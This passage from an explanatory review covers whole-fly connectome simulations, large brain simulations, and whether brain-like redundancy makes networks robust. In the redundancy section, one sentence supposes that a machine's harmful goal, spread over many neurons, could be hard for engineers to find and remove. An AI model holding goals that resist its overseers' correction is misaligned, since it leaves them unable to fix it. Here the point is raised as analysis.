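According to the model's equations, a single spike through one synapse raises the receiving neuron's voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts, because the input fades within milliseconds. A resting neuron sits 7 millivolts below its threshold, so roughly 160 excitatory synapses must act at the same moment to make it fire. This helps explain why most of the model stays silent. Even strong stimulation of the sugar-sensing neurons activates only 455 neurons.

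The main test concerned feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, a tube-like mouthpart. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. In the model, stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire in every run, but in only one of 100 runs after the researchers shuffled the connection strengths. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since Shiu and colleagues had chosen their constant so that sugar would drive MN9 strongly. The better evidence comes from results that they did not use in choosing it:

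- **Known feeding neurons.** Earlier experiments had found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger feeding. All ten responded in the model, and eight could activate MN9.
- **A screen in living flies.** The researchers used light to switch on 106 types of neuron, one type at a time. The model predicted that 11 of them would move the proboscis, and 10 did. Of the 95 that it predicted would not, four did.
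- **A surprise.** Biologists had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to food. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, and experiments in living flies confirmed it.

Across 164 testable predictions, 91% agreed with experiment. The screen inflates this figure because most types of neuron do not move the proboscis. Answering "no" for all 106 types would have scored 87%, against the model's 95%. Without the screen, the model's accuracy was 84%, which is still impressive for a model with one fitted number. Making that number 30% larger or smaller reduced overall accuracy from 91% to only 88% or 85%, respectively.

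The errors have recognisable causes. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a silent neuron does nothing. In a living brain, many neurons fire all the time, and inhibition can work by quietening them. The model also leaves out neuropeptides, and it missed the role of a feeding neuron called Usnea that probably works through them. Shiu and colleagues cite the Princeton worm experiments as a warning that their approach will do badly wherever such signals matter. They also say the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be right. The model is therefore much better at predicting which neurons a taste or a touch will reach than when or how strongly those neurons will fire. It has no body, and researchers simulate a taste by directly stimulating chosen neurons.

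### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Philip Shiu is head of engineering, put this model into a virtual body. A co-founder, Alex Wissner-Gross, posted a video of the virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean dust off its antennae, then walking on and eating. The company described the fly's brain as "uploaded". The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years and eventually a human one.

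Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the company's own technical account, is much more modest. The team combined Shiu and colleagues' brain model, Lappalainen and colleagues' vision network and NeuroMechFly, a published simulation of a fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons and updates the brain model. It then reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord. Some set the walking speed and others the direction. Controllers trained to imitate real flies then work out how to move the legs.

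The measured wiring connected taste and touch to those descending neurons. Engineers supplied the leg movements and chose by hand how strongly each descending neuron would affect the body. A fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, and Eon used only a few. Eon calls the vision component "decorative" because it barely affects what the fly does, and says the demonstration does not prove that structure alone can produce a fly's full behaviour. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu accepts that the simulated fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly". In the same article, Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia research campus, says any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly.

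### The digital sphinx

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Brunton's group at the University of Washington released a demonstration of the same problem. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a virtual fly's body to a simulation of the connectome of a worm, *C. elegans*. The fly's senses fed into the simulation, and a separate artificial network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's leg muscles. The fly learned to walk after they trained this network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for moving as real flies do.

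A worm has no legs, so its wiring can hardly contain instructions for using six, and the walking came from the training instead. The worm's neurons react to signals from the body, so the pattern of their activity carries information about where the legs are and how fast they are moving. A trained network can learn to turn almost any such pattern into suitable commands. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that a network of about 300 neurons has enough randomness for this to work.

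Eon's brain model differs from the sphinx because it issues high-level commands to controllers trained beforehand. The sphinx therefore does not prove that Eon's fly brain contributes nothing, but it does show that lifelike movement alone is not evidence that a connectome is producing the behaviour. Cowley suggests a control experiment in which researchers give a randomly connected network the same body and training. If the random network does as well, the fly's particular wiring was not needed. Researchers could also check how the behaviour changes when they switch off the parts they added.

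### Adding the nerve cord

Engineers had to supply the leg movements partly because FlyWire stops at the neck. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) describes MaleCNS, the map that Cho and colleagues used. MaleCNS was published in September 2026 and joins a male fly's brain to its nerve cord through an intact neck, so researchers can trace a path from the eyes to the legs. Its neurons belong to 11,710 types, and the map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. About 12% of the neurons in the male's brain are wired differently from the female's, but the sensory and motor neurons are largely the same.

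The map is free to download, and within days people were using it to make the videos of game-playing flies mentioned earlier. *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM*, an article on the Italian site IlSoftware.it, describes how the developer Alex Wormuth connected the map to the shooting game Doom. The program turned the brightness and colour of the screen into signals for selected visual neurons, and treated activity in other selected neurons as commands to move, turn or shoot. A fly's brain has no neurons for firing a gun, so Wormuth had to choose which ones would trigger a shot.

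Most of the demonstrations whose code Mineault could find did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of a simulated fly that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber acknowledged that it could play only the one song it had learned and made little use of what it saw. Mineault welcomed the public interest but said that nobody has uploaded a fly, and that getting a full loop to work through an intact connectome was still a research problem.

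### Running brain and cord without training

Two groups published attempts at that problem in the following two months. Neither trained its connectome, and both used the neuron equations from Shiu and colleagues' model.

In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) used BANC, a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord. Their model has 172,433 neurons and keeps every value from the earlier model. Before adding a body, they tested 15 pathways whose roles biologists already know, and wrote down in advance what would count as success. Seven passed, including the pathway from sugar to MN9, the one by which bitter tastes suppress feeding, and the one by which an approaching object triggers escape.

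Pathways generally worked if they supplied at least about 2% of the synapses onto the target neuron. Some failed because the map is incomplete. In a living fly, a large neuron called the giant fibre triggers the escape jump. It drives the jump muscle's motor neuron mainly through electrical gap junctions, which BANC does not record. BANC shows only 13 chemical synapses between them, too few to have any effect. The motor neuron responded once the researchers added a connection by hand.

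They then placed the network in the NeuroMechFly body and released it in nine arenas that contained 32 sources of odour among walls. The simulated fly reached 95% of the sources, against 18% for a degree-preserving rewired control. This is weaker evidence that the wiring can navigate than it appears, because two hand-written rules connect the network to the body, and one of them handles much of the navigation. That rule compares the odour on the fly's left and right and turns the fly accordingly. The network sets how strongly the fly turns, and whether towards the odour or away from it, through a single number called the valence, which is the balance between mushroom-body neurons that favour approach and those that favour avoidance.

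In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt this system to find out where the navigation came from. The table gives the average number of sources, out of 32, that each version of the rebuilt fly reached.

| Version of the rebuilt fly | Sources reached |
|---|---|
| Real wiring, full system | 22.8 |
| Real wiring, odour rule switched off | 1.9 |
| Real wiring, valence fixed at +1 | 23.5 |
| Shuffled wiring, valence fixed at +1 | 22.9 |
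| Mushroom body removed, valence fixed at +1 | 24.8 |

A random walk also reached 1.9 sources. With the valence fixed, a fly with scrambled wiring navigated as well as one with real wiring. The rebuilt fly did not match the original's score of 30.25 or meet the standard of closeness that Muñoz Arias had set in advance. But Minnick and colleagues had found a similar result for scrambled wiring in their own model. When they fixed the valence near its normal value in a smaller arena with three sources, flies without a mushroom body reached all three, and rewired flies reached 2.55 on average. They acknowledge that their experiment does not show that the connectome computes the turn. The real wiring does supply the signal that an odour is attractive, which passes through several layers of neurons and nearly vanishes when they shuffle the connections.

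This case adds to the lesson of the sphinx. Nobody trained the interface, and the model still passed the test that compares the real wiring with a rewired version. The test showed that the network's output depended on its wiring, but that output was a single number, and the skill viewers would notice came from the rule.

Muñoz Arias also ran both the female and the male map in simulated bodies. With both maps, sugar on the mouthparts made the proboscis extend in all five runs. Pushing on a leg joint activated motor neurons that resisted the push, and this reflex persisted in almost every case when motors or springs replaced the simulated muscles. In the male, a dark shape growing on one side activated the escape neurons on that side. Circuits in the nerve cord produced a rhythm for individual legs, but only after Muñoz Arias replaced the spiking neurons with a model of average firing rates.

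The wiring alone never kept the simulated fly upright. Its six legs did not coordinate, so it tipped over, and in the air it tipped past 45 degrees within a quarter of a second. To get walking and stable flight, Muñoz Arias had to add engineered controllers, including a flight controller that others had trained and that the connectome's descending neurons could steer. These failures do not prove that a fly's wiring lacks the information for walking, because the model leaves out neuromodulators and most gap junctions, and the simulated body loses half of its spin within about half a wingbeat, while a real fly takes about two.

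Both groups had trouble with synapse counts. The male map has 124 million synapses and BANC about 42 million, although the two flies have similar numbers of neurons. Much of that difference probably comes from how software detects synapses. Muñoz Arias had to use a smaller constant for the male, 0.18 millivolts against 0.275, to keep activity from spreading too widely. Detection also varies within a map. Kenyon cells, the neurons that represent smells in the mushroom body, typically have about 37 outgoing links in BANC, compared with about 200 in an earlier map. All of these differences will affect any model that bases connection strength on synapse counts.

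Minnick and colleagues also added a learning rule. While the fly smelled an odour, a reinforcement signal weakened the synapses through which Kenyon cells promote approach. Before training, all 20 simulated flies reached the odour, and afterwards none did. But flies that received the reinforcement without the odour learned to stay away almost as well, so the learning was not specific to that smell. About two-thirds of the model's Kenyon cells fired whether or not there was an odour, whereas only 5–10% of a living fly's respond to any one smell. Learning became specific to the odour only after the researchers kept the same learning rule but corrected another part of the wiring, cutting the strength of one class of synapse to 15% of what its count implied, a value they chose to make the activity resemble a living fly's.

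The next table separates what the wiring supplied in each fly-body or fly-brain model from what people added.

| Model | From measured wiring | Added by researchers or engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Shiu and colleagues, brain only | Connections and synapse counts, with predicted signs | Identical neurons, one fitted constant, direct stimulation of sensory neurons |
| Eon Systems | Route from taste and touch to a few descending neurons | Trained walking controllers, hand-chosen links from brain to body |
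| *The digital sphinx* | A worm's connections | A trained network that turns worm activity into fly leg movements |
| Minnick and colleagues | The signal that an odour is attractive, and seven of 15 tested pathways | The odour-turning rule, the basic gait, the learning rule |
| Muñoz Arias | Feeding response, leg reflex, leg rhythm, steering commands | Walking and flight controllers, a detector for escape signals |

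### Mouse-scale and human-scale simulations

Complete wiring maps exist only for brains much smaller than a mouse's, so simulations at that scale and above have to generate most of their connections from statistics. In 2025 researchers from the Allen Institute and Japan's University of Electro-Communications, with other partners, simulated the whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku. Their model neurons have many compartments, which makes them more realistic than the ones in the fly models. The team took the cell types and the overall pattern of connections from the Allen Institute's databases, but had no map of the individual synapses to copy.

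Larger simulations use simpler neurons. In 2012 IBM ran a network of 530 billion neurons on the Sequoia supercomputer, six times as many as a human brain has. In 2013 a Japanese and German team ran 1.73 billion neurons with random connections on Japan's K computer. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported a model with 86 billion neurons, the same number as a human brain. They used brain scans to estimate how strongly the brain's regions connect to each other, and adjusted the model until its activity resembled the signals from a person's functional MRI scan.

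| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Time to simulate one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | About 32 seconds |
| Random network, K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 40 minutes |
| Human-scale model, Fudan, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Roughly one to two minutes |
| IBM, Sequoia, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | About 26 minutes |

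All of these ran slower than a living brain, by factors from about 30 to 2,400. Small models can be slow too. Shiu and colleagues' fly brain model took about five minutes to simulate one second on a single processor thread, although faster software and hardware would shorten that. Speed depends on the computer, how detailed the simulated neurons are and how often they fire, so a faster model in the table is not necessarily a better one.

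A brain's abilities depend on which neurons connect and how strongly, so a network with the right number of neurons and the wrong connections is no closer to being a particular brain. In 2012, IBM simulated more neurons than a human brain has in order to test its computers, and the network did nothing that resembled thinking. The mouse model is a better attempt, because its cells and regional connections come from measurements. But it has no body and does not learn, and which individual neurons connect to each other is mostly a statistical guess.

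Eon's plan for a mouse faces the same shortage. Its fly depended on a finished map, but the largest piece of mouse brain mapped at the level of synapses is about a cubic millimetre, roughly one five-hundredth of the whole. A mouse model would also be harder to test. Shiu and colleagues could check their fly model because biologists can find the same type of neuron in different flies, switch it on with light and watch what happens. Fudan's model can't be checked in a comparable way, because many different networks could match the same coarse brain scan while differing in what almost every cell is doing.

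## Does redundancy make brains robust, and would copying it make machines robust?

Brains behave reliably although their parts are unreliable. Synapses often fail to pass on a spike, neurons respond differently each time they receive the same input, and cells die throughout life. People still recognise their friends and remember how to cook, and many recover speech or movement after a stroke. *Quantum error correction and biological error correction* (Whitehouse, Zenginoğlu and colleagues, 2026) draws on models in which brains spread each piece of information over many neurons, so single cells' errors average out. If so, a machine with the same overlapping circuits should be hard to break.

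Feng and Du (2026), in *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain*, go further and treat noise, variety and duplication as the sources of the brain's strength. If one pathway fails, they argue, others compensate, and the variety among neurons prevents catastrophic failures. They support this with findings from neuroscience but don't test it in a machine. Their argument supports copying brains only if redundancy is what makes brains reliable and machines built in the ordinary way lack it.

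### Voting with faulty parts

In 1952 the mathematician John von Neumann lectured on how to build a reliable machine from parts that sometimes fail. The lectures appeared in print in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. His simplest method is to give several copies of a machine the same input and accept the answer that most of them produce.

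Suppose there are three copies, each wrong 1% of the time, and their errors are independent. The vote goes wrong if two or all three err:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

Suppose three copies of a component each err independently 1% of the time, and the system takes the majority answer. The majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time, more than 30 times better than a single copy. If a fault in the shared power supply also makes all three err together 0.1% of the time, the total error rises to about 0.13%, because voting can't help when every copy gives the same wrong answer. Adding more copies reduces only the independent errors.

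| Copies voting | Error if copies fail independently | Error with a shared cause 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.101% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.10003% |

These figures assume that whatever counts the votes never errs. Von Neumann allowed for a counter made of the same faulty parts. If the counter errs with probability ε and each copy with probability η, the output is wrong with probability

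ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

When three copies of a part and the voter that takes their majority each fail 1% of the time, the result is wrong about 1.03% of the time, so the vote gains nothing on a single step. Voting helps in a long computation, where errors would otherwise accumulate until the output was no better than a coin toss. Von Neumann proved that repeated voting can limit the error if each part fails less than about 0.7% of the time, but his construction roughly triples the number of parts with each step. A computation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ parts.

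His better method carries each signal on a bundle of wires. The machine reads the signal as "yes" if at least 93% of the wires are active and as "no" if at most 7% are. After each operation, an extra layer of parts pushes the bundle back towards the nearer extreme, which stops small errors from accumulating. This works only if each part fails less than about 1.07% of the time. With parts that fail 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions in about 3% of operations. A bundle of 10,000 malfunctions two or three times in ten billion operations, and a bundle of 20,000 malfunctions less than once in 10¹⁸.

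Von Neumann applied these figures to the human nervous system. He assumed ten trillion parts, each acting ten times a second, and allowed one serious error in 10,000 years. Bundles of 20,000 to 30,000 would be enough, which he thought reasonable for parts as small as neurons. But he did not conclude that brains work this way, noting that nerves seem to signal quantities by how often they fire, while his bundles signal only yes or no, and that chemical processes alternate with electrical ones. About ten years later the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalled, in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, that von Neumann had been unhappy with the result because it required better neurons than he could expect real brains to have.

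Von Neumann also assumed that every part fails independently, though he thought it "a good deal more realistic" that failures depend on one another and on the state of the network. The assumption matters in the voting example, where a shared cause only a tenth as common as the individual errors accounts for most of the errors that remain after the vote.

### Copies and substitutes

Building the three units differently can reduce the effect of a shared cause of failure. Suppose each design has its own weakness, which shows up 0.1% of the time and disables only that design. When a weakness shows up, the vote fails only if one of the other two units also errs at that moment. The total error is about 0.036%, compared with 0.13% for three identical units.

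Biologists call the first arrangement redundancy and the second degeneracy. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally argued in 2001 that degeneracy, in which structurally different parts can do the same job, differs from duplication and is common at every level of biology. Eve Marder's group found a clear case in a small circuit that drives a rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. In 2004 they simulated about 20 million versions with different connection strengths and cell properties, and hundreds of thousands produced a realistic rhythm although their settings differed widely. When the group later heated living crab circuits beyond their normal temperature range, the rhythm broke down in different ways in different animals. Circuits that behave the same in ordinary conditions can therefore have different weak points.

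Parkinson's disease shows how redundancy can fail where degeneracy might have helped. A healthy person has hundreds of thousands of dopamine neurons in the affected part of the midbrain, and symptoms usually appear only after a large share have died. But these neurons resemble one another, and the same disease kills them. Feng and Du themselves attribute this kind of selective vulnerability, in Parkinson's and in motor neuron death in ALS, to the brain's variety.

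Recovery from a stroke looks more like degeneracy than redundancy, since surviving regions gradually take over work they did not do before. It also depends on plasticity. A model with frozen weights might keep working right after some damage, as a brain does, but it could not relearn what it had lost.

Different designs can still share errors. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately to the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because different people had trouble with the same parts of the problem. My voting calculation for three designs is therefore a best case.

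### Evidence for error checking in brains

The fly's sense of smell provides direct evidence of duplicate signals. Receptor neurons detect odours and pass their signals to projection neurons, which carry them deeper into the brain. In *Origins of correlated activity in an olfactory circuit*, Kazama and Wilson (2009) recorded from pairs of projection neurons. Pairs that received input from the same type of receptor neuron fired in synchrony even without an odour, and odours made the synchrony stronger. Kazama and Wilson concluded that this happens mainly because each receptor neuron connects to several projection neurons.

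According to Harvard Medical School, the duplicate signals go to two brain regions. In one, they converge on neurons that may use them to check for errors, since a faint signal that arrives on several lines probably comes from a real odour. In the other, they spread to separate destinations, so the duplication may only help distribute the signal.

The error checking proposed for the first region is a kind of vote and has the same weakness. Projection neurons with a common source inherit its errors, so if a receptor neuron fires when there is no odour, several of them may signal a smell that isn't there. The check mainly guards against noise that arises in the projection neurons themselves.

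Duplication also uses energy and space, and the cortex may limit how much it uses by concentrating duplication in some groups of neurons. *Heterogeneous and higher order cortical connectivity*, a 2025 article, combined a detailed model of cortex with wiring mapped by electron microscopy. Groups of neurons with relatively simple connections were efficient, while groups with more complex connections than chance would produce made the whole network more reliable. Both kinds coexist in one piece of tissue, so a copy that reproduced only the average wiring of the cortex might lose the benefit of having both.

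### Grid cells and fault tolerance

Real synapses fail far more often than the roughly 1% of the time that von Neumann's requirement allows. In *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks*, Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues (2022) used a failure rate of about 50% and asked whether a different kind of redundancy could make up for it.

They started from grid cells, neurons that help mammals track their location. Each grid cell fires at many places arranged in a regular lattice, and the lattice spacing differs between groups of cells. One group's activity repeats across space, so it can't identify a single place, but the combined activity of several groups can.

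As a simplified example, suppose a rat runs along a track marked from 0 to 14, and four groups of grid cells repeat every 3, 5, 7 and 11 marks. At mark 8, the groups register the remainders when 8 is divided by each of these numbers, which are 2, 3, 1 and 8. If noise changes the 1 to a 2, mark 8 still fits three of the four groups and no other mark fits more than two, so a circuit that picks the best fit will recover the right place. Each group provides a check on the others even though they are not copies of one another.

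Grid codes handle continuous noise in neurons' output much better than plain copying does. Averaging 100 copies of a neuron reduces the noise only tenfold. With a grid code, the chance of reading the wrong location falls exponentially as the number of grid spacings grows.

The circuit that reads the code is also made of noisy neurons. Correcting errors with faulty parts, called fault tolerance, is harder than correcting them with perfect ones. Zlokapa and colleagues proved that neural networks can be fault-tolerant. If the noise in each neuron and the failure rate of each synapse are below certain thresholds, a network can perform a computation of any length with as small an error as its designers want. The number of neurons needed grows only slightly faster than the length of the computation.

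To estimate the thresholds, the group simulated a network with ten spacings and repeated each part of the code 3,000 times. The network could tolerate synapses that fail about 70% of the time and neurons whose output noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. The group's estimates for real neurons are a 50% synaptic failure rate and a noise standard deviation of 0.5, both well below the thresholds.

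This is a stronger result than von Neumann's because it works with parts as unreliable as the brain's, but much of the tolerance comes from the thousands of repetitions. With ten spacings and no repetition, the threshold was low compared with biological noise. The proof also assumes that the noise in each neuron is independent, which is not true of the synchronised neurons in the fly's smell system. Real grid cells are known to represent position, but Zlokapa and colleagues modified the code so that it could also compute. They say experiments are needed to find out whether brains use fault-tolerant computation.

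Even if brains use this method, engineers can use it without copying a brain. Zlokapa and colleagues built their network from the mathematics of the code, without using a connectome. They suggest the method could help with energy-saving analog hardware, whose parts are noisier than those of digital chips.

### Artificial networks also survive damage

Ordinary artificial networks have spare capacity too. Engineers often remove a large share of a trained network's connections so that it needs less computation to run. Dropout, a common training method, switches off random neurons at each step so that the network learns not to depend on any one of them.

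The training procedure can also determine how widely a network's computation is spread across its neurons. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (November 2026) trained small networks to add numbers on a 31-hour clock. After standard training, the computation in the first hidden layer was spread over the equivalent of 154 of its 256 neurons, and about 84 neurons did almost nothing. When the researchers adjusted the training to give every neuron in that layer an equally strong learning signal, the network learned the same method of adding but spread it over the equivalent of 254 neurons.

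They deleted neurons at random from both kinds of network and measured accuracy as deletions increased. The networks that spread the work across more neurons lost less accuracy. But before any damage they were slightly less accurate, at 97.6% against 99.8%, and the concentrated networks learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using their idle neurons. Idle neurons therefore help a network learn something new, but they aren't backups, because they don't duplicate what the working neurons do.

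The task was tiny, and a large language model might behave differently. But one change to the training procedure made a network that was not based on a connectome more tolerant of damage, so such tolerance is not unique to brains.

Redundancy also solves a problem that digital machines rarely have. Neurons die and no one can replace them, but an AI company can store a trained network as a file and restore an exact copy if a chip fails. An emulation on a digital computer could be restored in the same way, and its simulated neurons would die only if the modellers programmed them to. Tolerating mistakes in the scan would be more useful to an emulation than tolerating the loss of neurons.

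### Deleting neurons from fly-wired networks

Some evidence suggests that biological wiring helps networks tolerate the loss of neurons. McAllister, Houghton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-random brain connectome wiring enables robust and efficient neural network function*, compared networks wired from a fly connectome with random networks that had equally few connections. They used echo state networks, in which the internal connections stay fixed and training adjusts only the output. Across eight cognitive tasks, the fly-wired networks kept more of their performance when neurons were lost. They were also more robust to changes in the overall strength of the input or internal connections. According to Cho and colleagues' summary of the findings, the two kinds of network had generally similar raw performance.

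Redundancy probably did not cause the robustness. The fly-wired networks tended to concentrate the work on each task in fewer neurons, and McAllister and colleagues found that an excess of neurons with connections back to themselves was enough to explain the robustness. An engineer could add such connections to a random network. They may also be rare in the fly as a whole, since Cho and colleagues' map of the male nervous system has only 101 among 25.6 million links. The comparison networks matched the connectome's sparsity but not each neuron's number of inputs and outputs, so they were a weaker test than controls that match both.

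Another recent experiment found real wiring to be fragile in the fly's compass, a ring-shaped circuit that tracks which way the animal is facing. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) found that reconstructions of this circuit can differ about as much as the circuits of two individual flies, and that such differences break trained models. In a pilot test, two models with the real wiring held a heading to within one degree over 40 steps. When the researchers multiplied every connection strength by a common factor, without retraining, the errors grew to between 11 and 49 degrees, depending on the model and the factor.

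Shiu and colleagues' feeding model, by contrast, lost little accuracy when its one constant changed by 30%. This is probably because predicting whether a taste signal will reach a motor neuron needs only a rough answer, whereas a circuit that holds a heading needs precisely balanced connections or the heading drifts. One part of a brain may therefore tolerate mapping errors that another part would not.

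### Substitutes depend on how much error is acceptable

Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, looked for substitutes in a simulation of the fly circuits that produce walking. Earlier researchers had reduced the simulation to 148 neurons that could still generate the walking rhythm. All but three were input and motor neurons that the task requires. Those three were interneurons, which connect other neurons, and removing any one of them stopped the model from walking properly.

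The team scored walking from 0 to 1 and measured how far the score dropped after each change. Removing one essential interneuron lowered the score by 0.912, but replacing it with a different neuron lowered the score by only 0.078. Whether the second neuron counts as a substitute depends on how large a drop is acceptable. If the limit is 0.10, the circuit has alternatives and is degenerate, but at 0.05 the 148-neuron circuit is the only one of its size that the team found to be good enough. The best circuit also differed by task. For two tasks, the best circuits had 155 and 149 neurons and shared only three of the 11 neurons that the search was free to keep or drop.

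Mahdavi and colleagues also use a formula that can detect backups. For two neurons, *i* and *j*, let *D* be the damage from removing the neurons in brackets:

γ = *D*(neither) + *D*(*i* and *j*) − *D*(*i*) − *D*(*j*)

If each neuron can compensate for the loss of the other, removing either one does no harm but removing both does, so γ is positive. The strongest interaction in the walking circuit had a γ of −0.89. Removing one neuron had already ruined the rhythm, and removing the other did little further harm. The two neurons worked together on the same job, and neither could replace the other.

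A search for the smallest working circuit removes spare parts, so it tends to make a nervous system look more fragile than it is. All the results also come from a simulator. But they do show that it is incomplete to say the brain has backups without specifying the task and how much error is acceptable, because a backup that keeps a fly walking with a slight limp might be too imprecise to control a surgeon's hand.

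### Failures that redundancy does not prevent

Many worries about AI concern failures in which no part is broken. An error-correcting code can detect inconsistent signals, but not signals that are consistent and false. If an experimenter moved the landmarks that the rat on the track uses to judge its position, all four groups of grid cells could indicate the same wrong position, leaving no inconsistency for the code to correct.

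A misleading input, like the shared power fault in the voting example, reaches every copy at once, and copies that learned the same thing will make the same mistake. An attacker can cause such shared failures with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. To measure resistance to them, researchers have to change the inputs rather than delete neurons. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026) changes the inputs to a network like Lappalainen and colleagues'.

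Redundancy can protect a goal from random damage, but learning can still change every copy of it at once. A person who becomes addicted to a drug may want very different things within a year, even though most of their neurons are still alive and their memory and speech still work. Redundancy could also make a machine's harmful goal harder for engineers to find and remove, because the goal would be spread over many neurons.

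## Do networks wired like a real brain outperform rewired ones?

Engineers can get redundancy without copying a brain, but a brain's wiring might have other useful features that nobody has thought to look for. One way to find out is to test whether an artificial network with a fly's or a worm's connections outperforms a similar network with scrambled connections. Several groups ran this comparison in 2026. The real wiring did clearly better in some tests, made no difference in others, and sometimes did worse.

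### Why the comparison needs scrambled networks

A connectome network that learns a task shows only that its wiring is good enough for that task. Even a worm's wiring, with a trained interface, was good enough to make a simulated fly walk. Real wiring also has general features that have little to do with any particular circuit, such as each neuron connecting to a tiny fraction of the others and some neurons having far more connections than the rest. If those features improve performance, an engineer could copy them without a connectome.

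Researchers test this with rewired controls, which keep some features of the real wiring and scramble the rest. Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built six kinds of control for the part of a fly's nerve cord that moves its legs (*How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*).

| Control | What it keeps from the real wiring |
|---|---|
| Random | The numbers of neurons and connections |
| Cell role | Also the number of connections from each role to each other role, such as sensory to motor |
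| Degree-preserving | Also each neuron's own number of inputs and outputs |
| Leg block | Also the number of connections between groups of neurons serving particular legs |
| Lineage block | As degree-preserving, plus the number of connections between groups of neurons with a common developmental origin |
| Leg and lineage | Both kinds of group |

If the real wiring beats only the random control, the advantage may come from something as simple as having a few highly connected neurons. If it also beats the last control, the advantage must come from more specific connections.

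To make a degree-preserving control, a computer picks two connections at random and swaps their targets. For example, if a sugar-sensing neuron connects to a neuron that moves the mouthparts, and a touch-sensing neuron connects to one that moves a leg, the swap connects the sugar-sensing neuron to the leg neuron and the touch-sensing neuron to the mouthpart neuron.

| | Target before the swap | Target after the swap |
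|---|---|---|
| Sugar-sensing neuron | Mouthpart neuron | Leg neuron |
| Touch-sensing neuron | Leg neuron | Mouthpart neuron |

After two connections swap targets, all four neurons have as many inputs and outputs as before, but sugar now moves the leg and touch moves the mouthparts. The computer rejects any swap that would duplicate an existing connection and repeats the procedure until little of the original wiring is left.

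The number of swaps affects how much of the original wiring remains. Each swap moves two connections, so after *s* swaps per connection, the chance that a given connection has never moved is about *e*^(−2*s*). Cho and colleagues made five swaps per connection in their fly network, which moves almost every connection at least once. About 0.6% of the original connections were still present afterwards, nearly all because later swaps happened to recreate them.

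Even a thorough degree-preserving shuffle changes several things at once. In Cho and colleagues' map, 30% of connections are matched by one running the other way between the same two neurons, but after shuffling only 0.5% were. Shuffling also cut the average shortest route from the leg's sensory neurons to the network's output neurons from 2.6 connections to 1.4. If the real wiring outperforms the shuffled version, its advantage could come from particular circuits, from two-way connections in general, or from the longer routes.

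The number of shuffled networks limits how much a win can prove. If the real wiring were no better than a shuffled one, its score would be equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. When *k* out of *n* shuffled networks match or beat it, the chance of ranking at least that high by luck is

(1 + *k*) / (1 + *n*).

By luck alone, a network wired like a real brain would beat one shuffled network half the time, all three of three a quarter of the time, and all 20 of 20 about 5% of the time (1/21). Training the same shuffled network several times doesn't lower these figures, because they depend on the number of different shuffles.

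### Controlling a simulated fly

*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the FlyWire brain map to control a virtual fly. Its network, FlyGM, passes signals along the measured connections. Each connection's strength is fixed at its synapse count, positive for excitation and negative for inhibition. Training adjusts how the fly's senses feed into the network, how each neuron responds to its input, and how the output neurons drive the body.

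The network first learned to imitate an existing controller and then improved by trial and error. Jin and colleagues compared it with a degree-preserving control, a random network and an ordinary layered network with more adjustable parameters, and trained them all the same way. The next table gives the average error in the fly's orientation, in degrees, at different walking speeds and rates of turning. The fastest turn is slightly more than one full rotation per second.

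| Network | 2 cm/s, straight | 3 cm/s, straight | 3 cm/s, moderate turn | 3 cm/s, fast turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real wiring, measured strengths | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Real wiring, equal strengths | 4.9 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 11.0 |
| Degree-preserving control, equal strengths | 7.8 | 7.8 | 9.7 | 13.6 |
| Random network, equal strengths | 12.1 | 11.3 | 17.5 | 125.4 |
| Ordinary layered network | 6.8 | 7.2 | 8.9 | 13.9 |

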